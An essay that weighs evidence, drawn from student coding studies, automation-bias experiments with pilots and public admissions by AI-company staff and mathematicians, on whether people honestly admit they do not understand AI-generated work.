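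In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 54 university computer science students to build a website for a game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent made more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. They also recognized that they understood it less well, and students' ratings of their own understanding tended to match their scores.

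The students still preferred the agent. Even those who had used the chatbot rated their preference for using an agent on future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run."

In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working developers said that when they programmed with AI, they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often and talked problems through with colleagues less. Talking less could prolong confusion when each member of a team thinks the others understand, because people discover that none of them understand mainly by talking to each other.

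None of these people risked much by being honest. The students got extra credit for taking part, and a developer who fills in a researcher's survey isn't telling a boss or a customer. The studies are good evidence that people can often tell when they don't understand what AI has produced, at least when asked, but they don't show that the same people would say so before a product launch.

### Failing to look

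The student who rarely reviewed the agent's changes wasn't deceiving anyone. People neglect checks even when checking takes only a glance, as in an experiment Skitka reports in *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, and half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the other instruments on the screen never did.

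The aid made six recommendations that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average. The aid also failed to signal six other events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without it missed 0.18.

Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also raised their correct responses from about 84 out of 100 to about 89. A company that judged such an aid by its average results would keep it, and might never notice that its staff had stopped looking at the instruments.

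People might check more carefully if they had to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to have this effect, and cite *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). It reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automated aids were more likely to check them and made fewer errors.

But that finding is about people who already felt accountable. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling careless pilots that they are accountable would achieve little. A comprehension audit might change people's habits because it has stronger consequences than the experiment did: a team that fails one has to stop work.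 But the pilots' results are weak evidence that it would.

When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. An engineer who says "I checked the soil figures" may therefore be wrong without lying. This makes it hard to identify pretence from what people say months later, and gives auditors a good reason to look for records from the time.

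### Passing off AI work as one's own

Shen and Tamkin found something closer to pretence while testing their experiment. In a first trial with 39 people, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers warned the next group more strictly, but about 25% still used it. Some used it on the quiz, presenting the AI's knowledge as their own on a test of what they had learned.

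Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, and found that people in the no-AI group followed the rule against using AI. This fits the argument that pretence depends on the chance of getting caught, although the second platform may also have had more honest users. The participants who broke the rule on the first platform may just have wanted to finish quickly. Their behavior shows that a substantial minority of people will break such a rule when it is hard to enforce, but it is much weaker evidence that an engineer with a career to protect would claim to understand a dangerous design.

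In March 2026, researchers on the Types Forum mailing list argued about similar behavior while discussing AI-generated conference submissions. One objected to authors submitting "something that you knowingly haven't understood." Michael Shulman replied that not every author has to understand every part of a paper, as long as each part has at least one author who does. Comprehension audits would hold teams at AI companies to much the same standard.

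Shulman also thought that students might assume the AI understood what it had told them, so they didn't need to understand it themselves. Boom (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, found this mistake unsurprising because developers have spent decades designing AI that seems to understand. These students would be mistaken about what their job was, rather than lying about having done it.

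The exchange gives no estimate of how often authors submit papers they can't explain. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because readers can't tell whether authors understand their own paper until someone asks them a hard question. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, warns that polished writing can make a gap in a mathematical argument harder to notice. Idrissi, a mathematician who uses AI heavily, won't put his name on an argument merely because it sounds convincing, but a less scrupulous author could.

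### People who have said so openly

Several people at AI companies have admitted that they have lost track of the models' work, even though competition might be expected to make them bluff. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers were becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work driven by the models, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

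An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they can't work out, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, has publicly described the company's stage of AI adoption. According to Bodkin and colleagues, development at that stage is automated and people step in only for exceptions. When a company is open about skipping checks in this way, its customers can take that into account.

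Mathematicians have also been open about what they don't understand. Levent Alpöge had already said that he hadn't mastered the mathematics around his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three days after its release, he explained why he had published only computer code: "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway." Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that other mathematicians were struggling to make sense of the proof. Nobody Kevin Buzzard had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions in the formal classification of finite simple groups. If mathematicians often pretended to understand, somebody would probably have made that claim.

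Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has suggested a way to accept a result without pretending to understand it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He won't say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Engineers can rarely take this middle position, because an engineer's signature on a bridge design is supposed to mean more than that others have vouched for it.

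### Why these admissions may be unrepresentative

Alpöge and other mathematicians had little to lose by admitting that they couldn't follow a proof that a machine had checked. Alpöge was less reliable about the length of the written version, which nobody else could check. His announcement said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. He later called the figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

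Confusion is also easier to admit when everyone shares it. Selsam was describing researchers in general, so he didn't make himself look worse than his colleagues. This fits Backus and Little's model, in which experts find it easier to say "I don't know" if the client will learn that nobody could have known. An engineer who was the only one confused, or believed they were, would have more to lose by admitting it.

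Some of the speakers were also protected from the consequences of admitting that they did not understand. The Anthropic employee was anonymous, and the company published the remark in a report arguing that AI was greatly speeding up its work, where an employee's confusion was partly evidence of how capable the product had become. Alpöge had just helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics and didn't need to impress anyone. A junior engineer at a small contractor, working on a bridge to a tight deadline, has neither kind of protection.

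Most of the admissions are also too general to trigger a rule that work must stop when people no longer understand it. That rule depends on someone saying something specific, such as "I approved this change on Tuesday and I can't explain it." Selsam and the Anthropic employee described only what their work had become like in general. Alpöge's admission was nearly specific enough, but it concerned a theorem that anyone could check.

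When people successfully pretend to understand AI work, the public doesn't find out. Suppose 1,000 engineers have approved AI work that they know they don't understand. Twenty say so publicly, the other 980 bluff, and 1% of the bluffers get caught. The public would hear of 20 honest engineers and about 10 bluffers, so honesty would seem twice as common as bluffing, when there were actually 49 bluffers for every honest engineer. The public could also hear the same 20 admissions if nobody was bluffing, because the other 980 sincerely thought they understood the work or had never looked at it closely enough to wonder.
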